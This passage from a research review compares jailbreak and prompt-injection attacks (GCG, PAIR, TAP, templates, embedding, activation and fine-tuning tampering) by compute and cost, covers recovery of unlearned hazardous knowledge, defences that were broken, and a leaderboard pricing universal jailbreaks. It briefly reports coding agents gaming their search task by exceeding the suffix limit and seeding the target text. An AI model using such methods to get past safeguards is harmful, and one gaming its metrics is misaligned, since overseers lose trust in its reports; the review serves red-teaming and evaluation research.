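| 8 billion | 246 TFLOPs | 47 TFLOPs | 5 |
| 400 billion | 10,700 TFLOPs | 243 TFLOPs | 44 |

GCG used 1.3 times as much compute as PAIR on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and ten times as much on the largest. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to GCG, because the compute it needed to reach 50% risk rose twentyfold between those two models. But the largest model has about 15 times as many weights, so most of that increase is the extra compute needed to run it. The drop in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance. Templates needed only 2.8 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, and still succeeded on 94% of behaviours.

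The comparison also depends on whether the judge's compute is counted. An attacker who reads the answers personally, or checks only the last one, avoids most of the compute of a template attack but very little of GCG's. Without the judge, a GCG step on an 8-billion-weight model takes 14 times as much compute as a PAIR step and more than 50 times as much as trying a template.

### Ten steps is a very short search

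With ten steps of 128 candidates, GCG tested only 0.5% of its usual number for each behaviour. Each step replaces one of the suffix's 20 tokens, so at least half of the suffix can't have changed. In the paper's example of a successful run, the final suffix still contained several of the exclamation marks that the search started from. Some of GCG's successes may owe little to optimisation, because the target got ten chances to answer a slightly different prompt. None of the three attacks resends the plain request ten times as a control.

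The short limit doesn't affect the table's compute figures for models on which GCG reached 50%, because a longer search would have used the same compute on the same early steps. The study can't show whether GCG would eventually overtake the others. A full GCG search on an 8-billion-weight model uses as much compute as about 8,800 PAIR prompts, so a comparison at equal compute should give PAIR thousands of prompts too.

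Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't run PAIR in its strongest form either. They used a single chain of up to ten prompts, with an attacker model of 7 billion parameters. Chao and colleagues had run 30 short conversations for each behaviour, because most successes came at the first or second prompt.

On the other hand, their judge probably inflated PAIR's success rate, because it read the rewritten prompt and the answer but not the original behaviour. In one published example, the behaviour was a request for how to download from a pirate site without getting caught. By the tenth prompt, the attacker model had rewritten this as a request for how to download and share open-source software, which is legal. The target explained how, and the judge marked the answer unsafe. GCG and templates keep the original request in the prompt, so they can't change the subject in this way. The paper doesn't report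 how often this happened, so the PAIR column is less certain than its narrow confidence intervals suggest.

### Searching with and without a gradient

PAIR and GCG differ in almost every respect, so comparing them can't isolate the value of the gradient. The benchmark that Ben-Tov and Sharif published with TROPT in June 2026 comes closer to isolating it. All 14 of its methods search for a 20-token suffix that makes the model more likely to begin its response with the same target text. Each method could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per run, about as much as one full GCG search, and some stopped well before that.

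The targets were four open models with 8 to 26 billion weights. With 15 harmful instructions and three seeds, that made 180 tasks. On each task, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss they reached, then averaged the ranks. The top four were:

| Method | Uses a gradient | Candidates per step | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Yes | 128 | About 3 |
| MAC | Yes | 256 | About 3.5 |
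| GCG | Yes | 512 | About 4.5 |
| RAL | No | 32 | About 5 |

PAL is GCG with small changes to how it picks candidates, and MAC is GCG with momentum. RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, so its shortlists of candidates are random. HotFlip, which picks candidates by the gradient alone and never checks the actual loss, came last.

In Ben-Tov and Sharif's statistical test, two average ranks must be at least 1.48 apart to differ significantly. GCG, the standard white-box attack, and RAL, a search with random shortlists, are only about half a rank apart, so RAL did about as well as GCG at equal compute.

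The gradient seems to help a well-tuned search, but the choice of batch size can cancel out the benefit. RAL tests 32 candidates per step and GCG tests 512, so the same compute budget gives RAL about 16 times as many steps. GCG may be using too much compute on each step. PAL, which uses a gradient and a smaller batch than GCG, ranked significantly better than GCG, and therefore better than RAL.

RAL also needs much more access than the term "black-box" implies. Ben-Tov and Sharif call it the strongest black-box method in the benchmark, but it requires the probability of every token in the target opening, given the tokens before it. An API that returns only text doesn't provide these probabilities, and TROPT's list of valid combinations allows RAL with this loss only on models with open weights. In the terms used here, RAL is a grey-box attack. It shows that a tester can do without gradients,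 but the tester still needs token probabilities.

The ranking stayed fairly similar under most other conditions. Its correlation with the harmfulness of the answers was 0.90. It had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking on a different task, planting passages that a search system will retrieve for chosen queries, and PAL, MAC and GCG again led. Cutting the compute to a third hardly changed the order of the methods (a correlation of 0.98), but cutting it to a thirtieth, or 10¹⁶ FLOPs, lowered the correlation to 0.58. Methods that build the suffix one token at a time do well early and then stop improving. By the formulas, ten steps of GCG at the settings in *Risk Under Pressure* take about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs on an 8-billion-weight model, a fifth of the smallest budget.

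A well-written prompt may matter more than any of these methods. In a separate test on Gemma-3-12B, Ben-Tov and Sharif used a classifier to score how harmful the model's answers were to 100 instructions that no search had used. The average score was 2% with a meaningless fixed suffix and 72% with the same suffix inside a template that Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote by hand. Optimising a suffix for one instruction inside that template added at most about six points. That search used up to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per suffix, whereas the template was already public and could be reused without any search.

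### Penalising extra steps

FLOPs don't capture every cost of an attack. Each call to a company's service gives the company another chance to notice the attacker and step in. For this reason, Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, proposed deducting something from the success rate for every extra call. Each behaviour scores

max(0, S − c(K/N)²),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of steps after the first, N is the most steps the attack could take, and c sets the size of the penalty. They chose c = 0.2. A success at the first step then scores 1, one halfway to the limit scores 0.95, and one at the limit scores 0.8. The average over all behaviours is the adjusted success rate.

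They tried this on 100 JailbreakBench behaviours, with 250 steps for GCG, 20 for PAIR and one for PAP, which rewrites a request once in a persuasive style:

| Target | GCG | GCG, adjusted | PAIR | PAIR, adjusted | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54% | 45% | 17% | 14% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 39% | 31% | 25% | 25% |
| Zephyr-7B | 53% | 45% | 60% | 48% | 61% |

The adjustment is unsuitable for comparing different attacks because it divides the number of steps by each attack's own limit. PAIR's twentieth query therefore receives the same penalty as GCG's last step, which comes after about 128,000 candidates. PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its score on every model, the largest deduction possible. Menon and Cheng report that PAIR always used all 20 steps, so its penalty reflects a setting rather than how soon it succeeded.

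Counting calls as a fraction of the limit also fits GCG poorly. An attacker who has the weights runs the search in private and sends the service only the finished suffix, so the company has one chance to notice. Counting calls makes sense for black-box attacks on a monitored service, though the plain number would be more informative than a fraction of the limit.

GCG, the white-box attack, beat PAIR on two of the three models, but these results are not adjusted for compute. With 512 candidates per step, 250 steps of GCG take about 180 times as much computation as 20 steps of PAIR. On Vicuna, that is more than 50 times as much computation per success. Menon and Cheng used probe sampling, which screens candidates with a smaller model, but it is unlikely to save that much. PAIR's 17% success rate on Vicuna is also far below the 88% that Chao and colleagues reported with up to 90 queries, a different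 attacker model and a different judge.

### Equal iterations, unequal attempts

*Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, 2026) compares three attacks, AttnGCG, GPTFuzzer and PAPILLON, on Llama-3.1-8B with 18 HarmBench behaviours. Each attack ran for 500 iterations. AttnGCG is a version of GCG that also rewards suffixes that the model's attention mechanism weights more heavily. GPTFuzzer mutates jailbreak templates that people wrote. PAPILLON is similar, but it starts with no templates and writes new ones for each behaviour.

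| Attack | Behaviours | Time | Queries to the target | API fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 | 6 h 26 min | Not counted | None |
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 | 3 h 9 min | 9,000 | $0.47 |
| PAPILLON | 4 of 18 | 5 h 47 min | 6,600 | $2.70 |

The team warns that a single behaviour could change the ranking. The warning is fair about the other two places but too cautious about first place, because a gap of 15 to 4 is very unlikely to be chance.

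"500 iterations" meant something different for each attack. AttnGCG ran 500 steps on each behaviour, after which a single answer went to the judge. GPTFuzzer made 500 templates in total and tried each one on all 18 behaviours. A behaviour counted as a success if any of those answers passed both GPTFuzzer's own classifier and the judge. GPTFuzzer therefore had up to 500 chances per behaviour, while AttnGCG had one. This could matter a great deal, since GCG did far better on Llama 2 when Liao and Sun tested every candidate.

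GPTFuzzer's low cost comes from sharing templates between behaviours, as with other reusable attacks. PAPILLON's fees covered new rewrites for each behaviour, which its mutator model sometimes refused to write. The fees exclude the cost of running the target locally and the work of writing GPTFuzzer's 25 starting templates. Martignago and colleagues think some of these templates may already have worked on Llama-3.1-8B with little change.

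### A test that needs no judge

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared GCG with TAP, the tree-search method that grew out of PAIR. Their attacks were prompt injections, hidden in text that an AI agent reads while doing a job for its user. They used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an injection might try to make the agent send an email or transfer money. A program checks whether the agent did it, so the success rate doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

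They combined 20 ordinary jobs with 16 malicious goals to make 80 test cases in four settings, ran each attack with four seeds, and tried every resulting injection six times. GCG searched for 800 steps with 256 candidates each, which is close to its usual budget. TAP used GPT-5 to write injections and GPT-5-mini to score them. On Qwen3-4B, the results were:

| | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, one injection per case | 23.0% | 44.6% |
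| Success rate, one injection for many cases | 24.1% | 45.2% |
| Hours per run, one injection per case | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Hours per run, one injection for many cases | 21.9 | 2.4 |

TAP succeeded about twice as often as GCG in less time. This isn't a comparison at equal compute, because the hours leave out the compute GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini used on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes. But GCG succeeded less often even though it searched 160 times as many candidates here as in *Risk Under Pressure*, so the short search in that study probably isn't the only reason GCG did badly there.

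TAP did better even though GPT-5-mini, which scored injections during the search, was right only 52% of the time when it predicted that one would work on Qwen3-4B. More accurate scoring might have widened TAP's lead.

Hofer and colleagues also replaced GCG's gradient with random choices, keeping the number of steps and candidates the same. In the two settings they tested, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and ordinary GCG about 25%. This is a cleaner test of the gradient than comparing GCG with RAL, where the batch sizes differed, but it used only one small model. The loss rewarded a sentence in which the agent agrees to act, while success required the right action with the right details, so lowering the loss faster may do little to raise the success rate.

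### What the comparisons depend on

The studies that measured computation found that rewriting prompts takes less of it than searching for tokens. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compares four kinds of attack by FLOPs, as *Risk Under Pressure* does, and likewise reports that prompt-based methods are more efficient. It also found that success rises quickly with computation and then levels off. An attack that leads at a small budget can therefore fall behind at a larger one if its success rate levels off at a lower value. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* also reports that attacks improve smoothly with computation, and that larger models aren't reliably more robust without safety training.

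The advantage of black-box methods may not last, because it depends on the attacker model. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as TAP's attacker, success on Qwen3-4B fell from 44.6% to 36.6% for separate injections and from 45.2% to 10.7% for shared ones. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) describes a similar pattern across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, where success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. *Risk Under Pressure* and the AgentDojo test both used conditions that suit PAIR and TAP. In the first, the attacker had 7 billion weights and no target had more than 8 billion, and in the second, GPT-5 attacked a model with 4 billion.

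With GPT-5 as both attacker and target, TAP succeeded less than 5% of the time. GCG doesn't rely on an attacker model, but it needs the target's weights, so it couldn't search on GPT-5, and the suffixes it found on open models worked less than 1% of the time. These results don't show how a full gradient search on a frontier model would compare with TAP, and only a developer with the weights could find out. The test would be expensive, and the developer would also have to give the black-box attack the same amount of compute, which on a model with 400 billion weights means tens of thousands of prompts for every behaviour.

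## When access to model internals is worth having

At equal compute, attacks that use only a model's answers have mostly done at least as well as gradient search, and in TROPT's benchmark even random shortlists worked about as well as GCG's. Saving compute on jailbreaks is therefore a weak reason to want a model's weights. A better reason is that a failed black-box search is hard to interpret. If PAIR fails to get an answer to a request, the model may lack the information, it may have the information but reliably refuse to give it, or the attacker model may have written poor prompts. Sending more prompts can't fully distinguish between these explanations.

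*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to outside auditors. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can show that there are none, and the result depends on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. An auditor who can only send queries also can't test the model separately from its filters, so a good result may come entirely from the filters.

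They also argue that white-box attacks are stronger, which holds best for image classifiers. They concede that some black-box methods are competitive for language models, but still recommend using both kinds because each finds different failures. A search that writes ordinary sentences would almost never find the unreadable suffixes that GCG does. In a later example, safety training made PAIR less successful against Qwen3-4B-SafeRL but made GCG more successful.

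An auditor who can read a model's internal states can also look for evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. If a classifier that reads the model's internal states couldn't tell whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against flattery than any number of harmless answers. But the classifier may fail because it is a poor one, just as a prompt search may miss a failure that exists.

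### Changing embeddings and activations

Instead of reading the internal states, a tester can change them and see whether the missing behaviour appears. An embedding attack adds a change δ to the prompt's embeddings e and minimises

L(e + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss on a wanted answer and ε limits the size of the change. Unlike GCG, an embedding attack doesn't have to end with real tokens, so ordinary gradient descent is enough. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) reports that such attacks broke the safety training of four open models orders of magnitude faster than earlier attacks, and with less computation than fine-tuning. A single attack could also work on harmful requests outside its training set.

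An activation attack makes a similar change deeper in the model, to the activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a change to the activations at layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. Some earlier work they cite uses a simpler method, which removes from the activations one direction that the model's refusals depend on.

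A successful attack can show that the model still holds the knowledge, but it doesn't show that customers of a chat service, who can't do any of this, could get the same answer with a prompt. Both attacks leave the weights unchanged, so a correct answer must come from either the weights or the attack itself. The attack can supply the answer because an attacker with enough freedom can force a model to output text it would never have produced from its own knowledge. Che and colleagues reduced this risk by training one change for all questions, which leaves little room to encode the answer to each.

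### Fine-tuning and knowledge that survives

Fine-tuning attacks change a model's weights through a short round of extra training. The tester then has to rule out that this training supplied the answers. Suppose a developer claims to have removed all knowledge of chess openings from a model. A tester trains it briefly on articles about the history of chess clubs, and afterwards it can reproduce the openings. The articles didn't contain them, so the information must already have been in the weights.

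Che and colleagues ran this kind of test on unlearning, training meant to remove knowledge from a model. They used eight unlearning methods to make 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that did badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. They tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and six tampering attacks, which change activations or weights. The table shows the best version from each of four methods. RR redirects the model's internal states on hazardous topics, and RMU scrambles them. ELM trains the model to imitate a model that lacks the knowledge, and TAR trains it against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

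| Version | Accuracy, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Random guessing would score about 25%. A tester who used only these prompt attacks would have concluded that RR had removed nearly all the knowledge, yet tampering brought almost all of it back. TAR resisted best, but it left a model that could barely hold a conversation.

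A single fine-tuning step on 64 texts from a collection of harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The papers may have contained a few useful facts, but one step is hardly enough to teach a subject. Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning took at most 16 steps, although their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50. This discrepancy doesn't affect the single-step result.

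Training takes about six FLOPs per weight for each token, and the texts had at most 512 tokens, so the single step took no more than

64 × 512 × 6 × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

This is 0.4% of a full GCG search and less than half of a PAIR search that uses all 90 queries. A tester who has the weights also needs to fine-tune the model only once, because the altered model can then answer every question in the test.

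### Does tampering predict what prompts can do?

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. But the prompt attacks were fairly weak. GCG ran for 10 to 50 steps instead of the usual 500, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap. Che and colleagues also used a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which the team members working on the defences couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 versions.

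Tampering has been compared to testing a building under loads far heavier than it will have to carry. If fine-tuning can't recover some knowledge, prompts probably can't either. But prompts may fail to recover knowledge that fine-tuning can, so a developer who uses the fine-tuning result to predict the danger from API access will often overestimate it.

Milder forms of tampering better predicted which versions were most vulnerable to prompts. Two of them, fine-tuning on unrelated text and pruning (deleting the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least), still predicted vulnerability to the institute's private attack. Che and colleagues also used the results of four other attacks to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would work on each version. When the four could include tampering attacks, the correlation with the true result rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain is modest, and every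 version came from the same model. Tampering results on one biology test were also mostly poor predictors of performance on another.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine tampering attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, and tuned each attack for each model over 40 trials. They accepted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, because a model that has lost most of its abilities is little use to an attacker. Without this limit, the most harmful settings for one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%.

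Even with the limit, every model had at least one attack that reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. In smaller trials, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-32B were about as easy to tamper with as the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. Embedding attacks had comparatively mild effects on the models with 7 to 8 billion weights, so a tester who used only those attacks would have underestimated what fine-tuning could do.

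Tampering tests, like prompt searches, can mislead if the attack is too weak. With tuned settings, the Booster defence against harmful fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack used few training steps and little harmful data. Against the full attack, the score was at least 0.82.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Most published defences have a narrower purpose than removing knowledge. They are supposed to stop harmful prompts from working. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 of them, most of which had reported success rates near zero in their original papers. They used GCG, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. Success rates were above 90%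 for most of the 12. The table shows six of them:

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Gradient | 96% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt internal states linked to harm | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Search | 96% |
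| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | Over 95% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Runs an agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 76% |

Circuit Breakers uses the same technique as RR, the unlearning method that the prompt attacks in Che and colleagues' test barely affected. The results don't contradict each other, because refusing requests is different from losing knowledge. But an intensive prompt search completely defeated the technique in Circuit Breakers, which suggests that stronger prompts might have recovered more knowledge from the RR model too.

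RPO was the only defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked with gradients, so the near-tie in the first two rows is their only direct comparison. It is weak evidence about the value of gradients. Both attacks succeeded almost every time, so neither could do much better than the other, and even with 200 behaviours a two-point gap could easily be chance. The reinforcement learning attack also had more than black-box access, since it needed token probabilities to include the likelihood of a harmful target text in its reward.

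Nasr and colleagues nevertheless call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable". They picked attacks to suit each defence and didn't limit computation, so we can't use their results to rank the four methods. The results do show that attackers could get past many defences without gradients.

Knowing how a defence worked was more useful than gradients in one case. The defence, MELON, repeats an agent's task with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. Nasr and colleagues attacked it with a search in which a language model wrote the prompts, and succeeded 76% of the time without giving the model details of the defence. When they gave it full details, it wrote instructions that applied only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%. Casper and colleagues call access to such documentation "outside-the-box"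 access, and they want auditors to have it along with the weights.

As a group, people did better than the search. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries. But this compares hundreds of people with one run of a program. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

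The success rates also depend heavily on the model behind the defence. Against Spotlighting, the search succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues think running more searches in parallel would bring the rate on GPT-5 Mini close to the rate on Gemini, but they didn't test this.

### Coding agents that design attacks

White-box attacks also take skill to write and tune. Nasr and colleagues ran GCG much as its inventors described it, so a better gradient method might have worked better. *Claudini* (2026) describes how coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, searched for better methods. The researchers gave each agent 33 published search methods, their results, and a script that tested new methods within a fixed number of FLOPs. In each of about 100 rounds, the agent studied the results, wrote a new method and tested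 it.

The practice task was to find a 15-token suffix that made a small open model output ten random tokens. Because the target had no meaning, a method could do well only by searching better. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, needed six attempts to beat the best result from a standard tuning program, which had run 100 trials of each of 25 published methods. The agent's best method eventually reached a loss about a tenth as high.

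The researchers then tried the new methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which has the MetaSecAlign defence. The attack had to make the model output a fixed word instead of following the user's instructions. With 10¹⁸ FLOPs per attack, the best new methods succeeded on 100% of the 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after tuning. An agent also designed methods against an open safety classifier, and these beat the published ones on requests the agent hadn't practised on.

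Only the search algorithm carried over from the practice models, and it still had to be run again for each case using Meta-SecAlign's gradients. The model could also be broken without access to its weights. Nasr and colleagues' search had already succeeded 96% of the time, and successful attacks took a median of 37 queries. Their goal was to make an agent take a harmful action, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable.

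The agents mostly combined and retuned known ideas. Claude and another model, Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination, built on a newer form of continuous relaxation. Older relaxation methods had done badly in Zou and colleagues' tests, so the approach may have been more promising than it looked. But on Llama 2, the two new methods that did best overall did worse than GCG with tuned settings, reaching losses of 4.2 and 4.5 compared with 3.1. The perfect score on Meta-SecAlign may also be slightly too high for an attacker who sends ordinary text, because the researchers tested token sequences directly, and some of those sequences might split into different tokens when typed.

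Someone also has to check what the agents are doing. After running out of real improvements, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and searched for lucky random seeds. GPT-5.5 found that putting the target text in the starting suffix gave a very low loss without improving the search.

Even so, the engineering was inexpensive. The agents ran on subscriptions costing $20 to $200, and each run used five A100s. If the practice budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs applied to each of the five random targets, 100 rounds took at most 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. That is about 35 GPU-hours at the H100 speed assumed earlier, or $70 at $2 an hour, not counting the computation used to run the agents.

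Running the finished method on the 50 test cases could take another 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, as much as all the practice rounds. The tester has to repeat the search for every prompt, even if the method is designed only once and a better one needs fewer steps. *Claudini* therefore makes white-box attacks more accessible to testers without specialist skills, but it doesn't remove the main objection to optimising every prompt separately. Agents could presumably design better black-box attacks in the same way.

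The paper argues that researchers should consider a defence credible only if it survives attacks an agent designed against it. At this price, that standard seems reasonable for any defence with public weights.

### Which attackers the test should represent

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. Black-box results reflect how the system would behave in practice, and this access carries fewer risks than stronger access. The argument is strong for closed models, because most attackers have only the API. The 28% that prompts recovered from the RR model is a better guide to what such attackers could get today than the 66% that tampering recovered. The gap between the two figures still matters to a developer, because the model holds knowledge that a better prompt could recover.

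Some API customers can tamper with closed models too. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed GPT-3.5's refusals by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, through a service OpenAI sold. If a company offers fine-tuning, its safety tests should cover fine-tuned versions of the model. Weights can also leak or be stolen, and a developer has to judge that risk by how well it protects them.

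The argument for black-box testing is much weaker for open models, because anyone with the weights has white-box access that the developer can't take back. A model that resists every prompt attack may still lose its refusals after a few minutes of training, so a prompt-only test leaves out the easiest attack. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release mention no tampering attacks. Testers of open models should try fine-tuning before any long prompt search, especially if they are worried about dangerous knowledge. Prompt attacks are still worth testing, because many people will use the model through services that don't let them change it.

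An outside auditor can test a closed model's internals without receiving a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the auditor's programs on the developer's computers, or secure rooms on the developer's premises. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. Designing such an interface is difficult because some results an auditor might reasonably request would contain enough information to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for the developer to object to a particular request and have someone else settle the dispute.

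## Testing deployed frontier models by the cost of breaking them

Developers of the leading closed models do not release the weights, so independent testers mostly send prompts and read the answers, as customers do. They therefore test the whole service rather than the model alone.

OpenAI describes three layers of protection for GPT-6 Astra: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen its use, and later detection of abuse, so that the company can act against the people responsible. Anthropic gives different users the same model with different safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. According to SecurityWeek, the earlier Fable 5 automatically switches to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, in sensitive areas such as biology and cybersecurity. An attack success rate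 for Fable 5 may therefore reflect two models and a set of filters together.

Testing can also change how the system responds to the tester. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who sends thousands of harmful prompts from one account is likely to be flagged, and will then be testing a stricter system than a new customer would use.

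### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, launched a public ranking of closed models by the cost of finding a reusable attack. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one area. They tested five areas (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber) with 72 requests in each. Half the requests ask for dangerous technical detail without stating a purpose, and the other half are openly harmful.

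They collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 variants. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Trying every variant on every request with four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts, so they narrowed the field in three stages:

1. Try each variant on eight requests per area. It stays in the running for that area if it works on at least four.
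2. Try the survivors on 24 other requests, again keeping those that work on at least half.
3. Try the remaining variants on all 72 requests, and count those that reach 75%.

The first stage alone takes 240,000 prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, puts the total at several hundred thousand. The results were:

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
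|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost per universal jailbreak, random variants | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. Both sets had their highest and lowest success rates in much the same areas, so the expert probably exploited the same weaknesses more effectively instead of finding new ones.

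In its launch statement, FAR.AI overstates one result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that works in every area tested. A variant needed to pass in only one area, and Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

The judge may partly explain that. A response counted as a success only if it passed three automated checks, for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the checks wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes, including a third of those in biology. If they missed a third of a variant's successes, a variant that worked on all 72 biology requests would score 67% and fall short of the bar. Some variants must have lost fewer, because ten expert variants did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Even so, the count of zero in biology is weaker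 evidence of safety than it seems.

Some evidence on Claude and GPT models doesn't depend on the automated checks. FAR.AI's staff read 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, predecessors of the two models in the table, and after a second review classified none as a successful jailbreak.

GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to jailbreaks may have come largely from the filters around the model. OpenAI reports that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, Sol refused 59% of requests and the later Astra refused 91.5%. Sol's rate seems low for a model in which FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreak. OpenAI may have used harder attacks than FAR.AI, but filters could also explain the difference if they blocked many answers that Sol itself would have given.

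### How a search becomes a price

The $58 is the amount spent on API calls divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying the cost per jailbreak by the number found gives a total of about $3,700 for the random search on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for the one on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures exclude the cost of building the toolkit and replacing any accounts the provider closes. Timm and colleagues accept that, for an attacker without their tools, the cost per jailbreak measures relative difficulty rather than an actual price.

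If the search finds nothing, the division is impossible, but the failure still contains information. Suppose that a share r of all possible variants are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random variants include none is

(1 − r)^1000 ≈ e^(−1000r),

which falls to 5% when r is 0.3%. A tester who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than three variants in a thousand work. An attacker drawing from the same pool should then expect to spend at least a third of what the tester spent before finding one. This is a lower estimate, and it applies only to that pool. An attacker with a different method might find a jailbreak for $50, and the calculation would still be correct.

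It's less clear how FAR.AI arrived at $14,200. The detailed calculation uses each model's own price per attempt, yet the lower estimate is $14,200 for every model and area where the search failed, including Grok 4.5 in biology. Grok's entire random search cost about $3,700, which by the simple method would support a lower estimate of at most $1,200. The estimate also stays the same for an attacker who skips the eight-request screen and tries every variant on 103 requests, which should take about 13 times as many attempts. The figure looks like a common cap, not an estimate for each model. The best evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to break is that none of the 1,500 variants worked on either, while hundreds worked on the other two models.

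Timm and colleagues also calculated what an attacker would spend to find a single universal jailbreak. This attacker screens variants on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first success. The calculation also corrects for near-duplicates, because ten working variants of one idea give a random search fewer separate chances of success than ten different ideas would.

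| Area | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Skipping the screen makes the attack five to eleven times as expensive, so the price depends on the attacker's procedure as well as the model's defences. The models stay in the same order, but the areas change places. Cyber was Grok's weakest area by simple division, at $24 per discovery, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four to break.

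The UK AI Security Institute instead measures the difficulty of breaking a model in hours of expert work. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. Expert time includes the skill and persistence that a toolkit's API bill leaves out, though it must vary a good deal between experts. The institute eventually broke every system it tested, which is a good reason not to assume that a model costing "over $14,000" to break is unbreakable.

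### A separate search for every request

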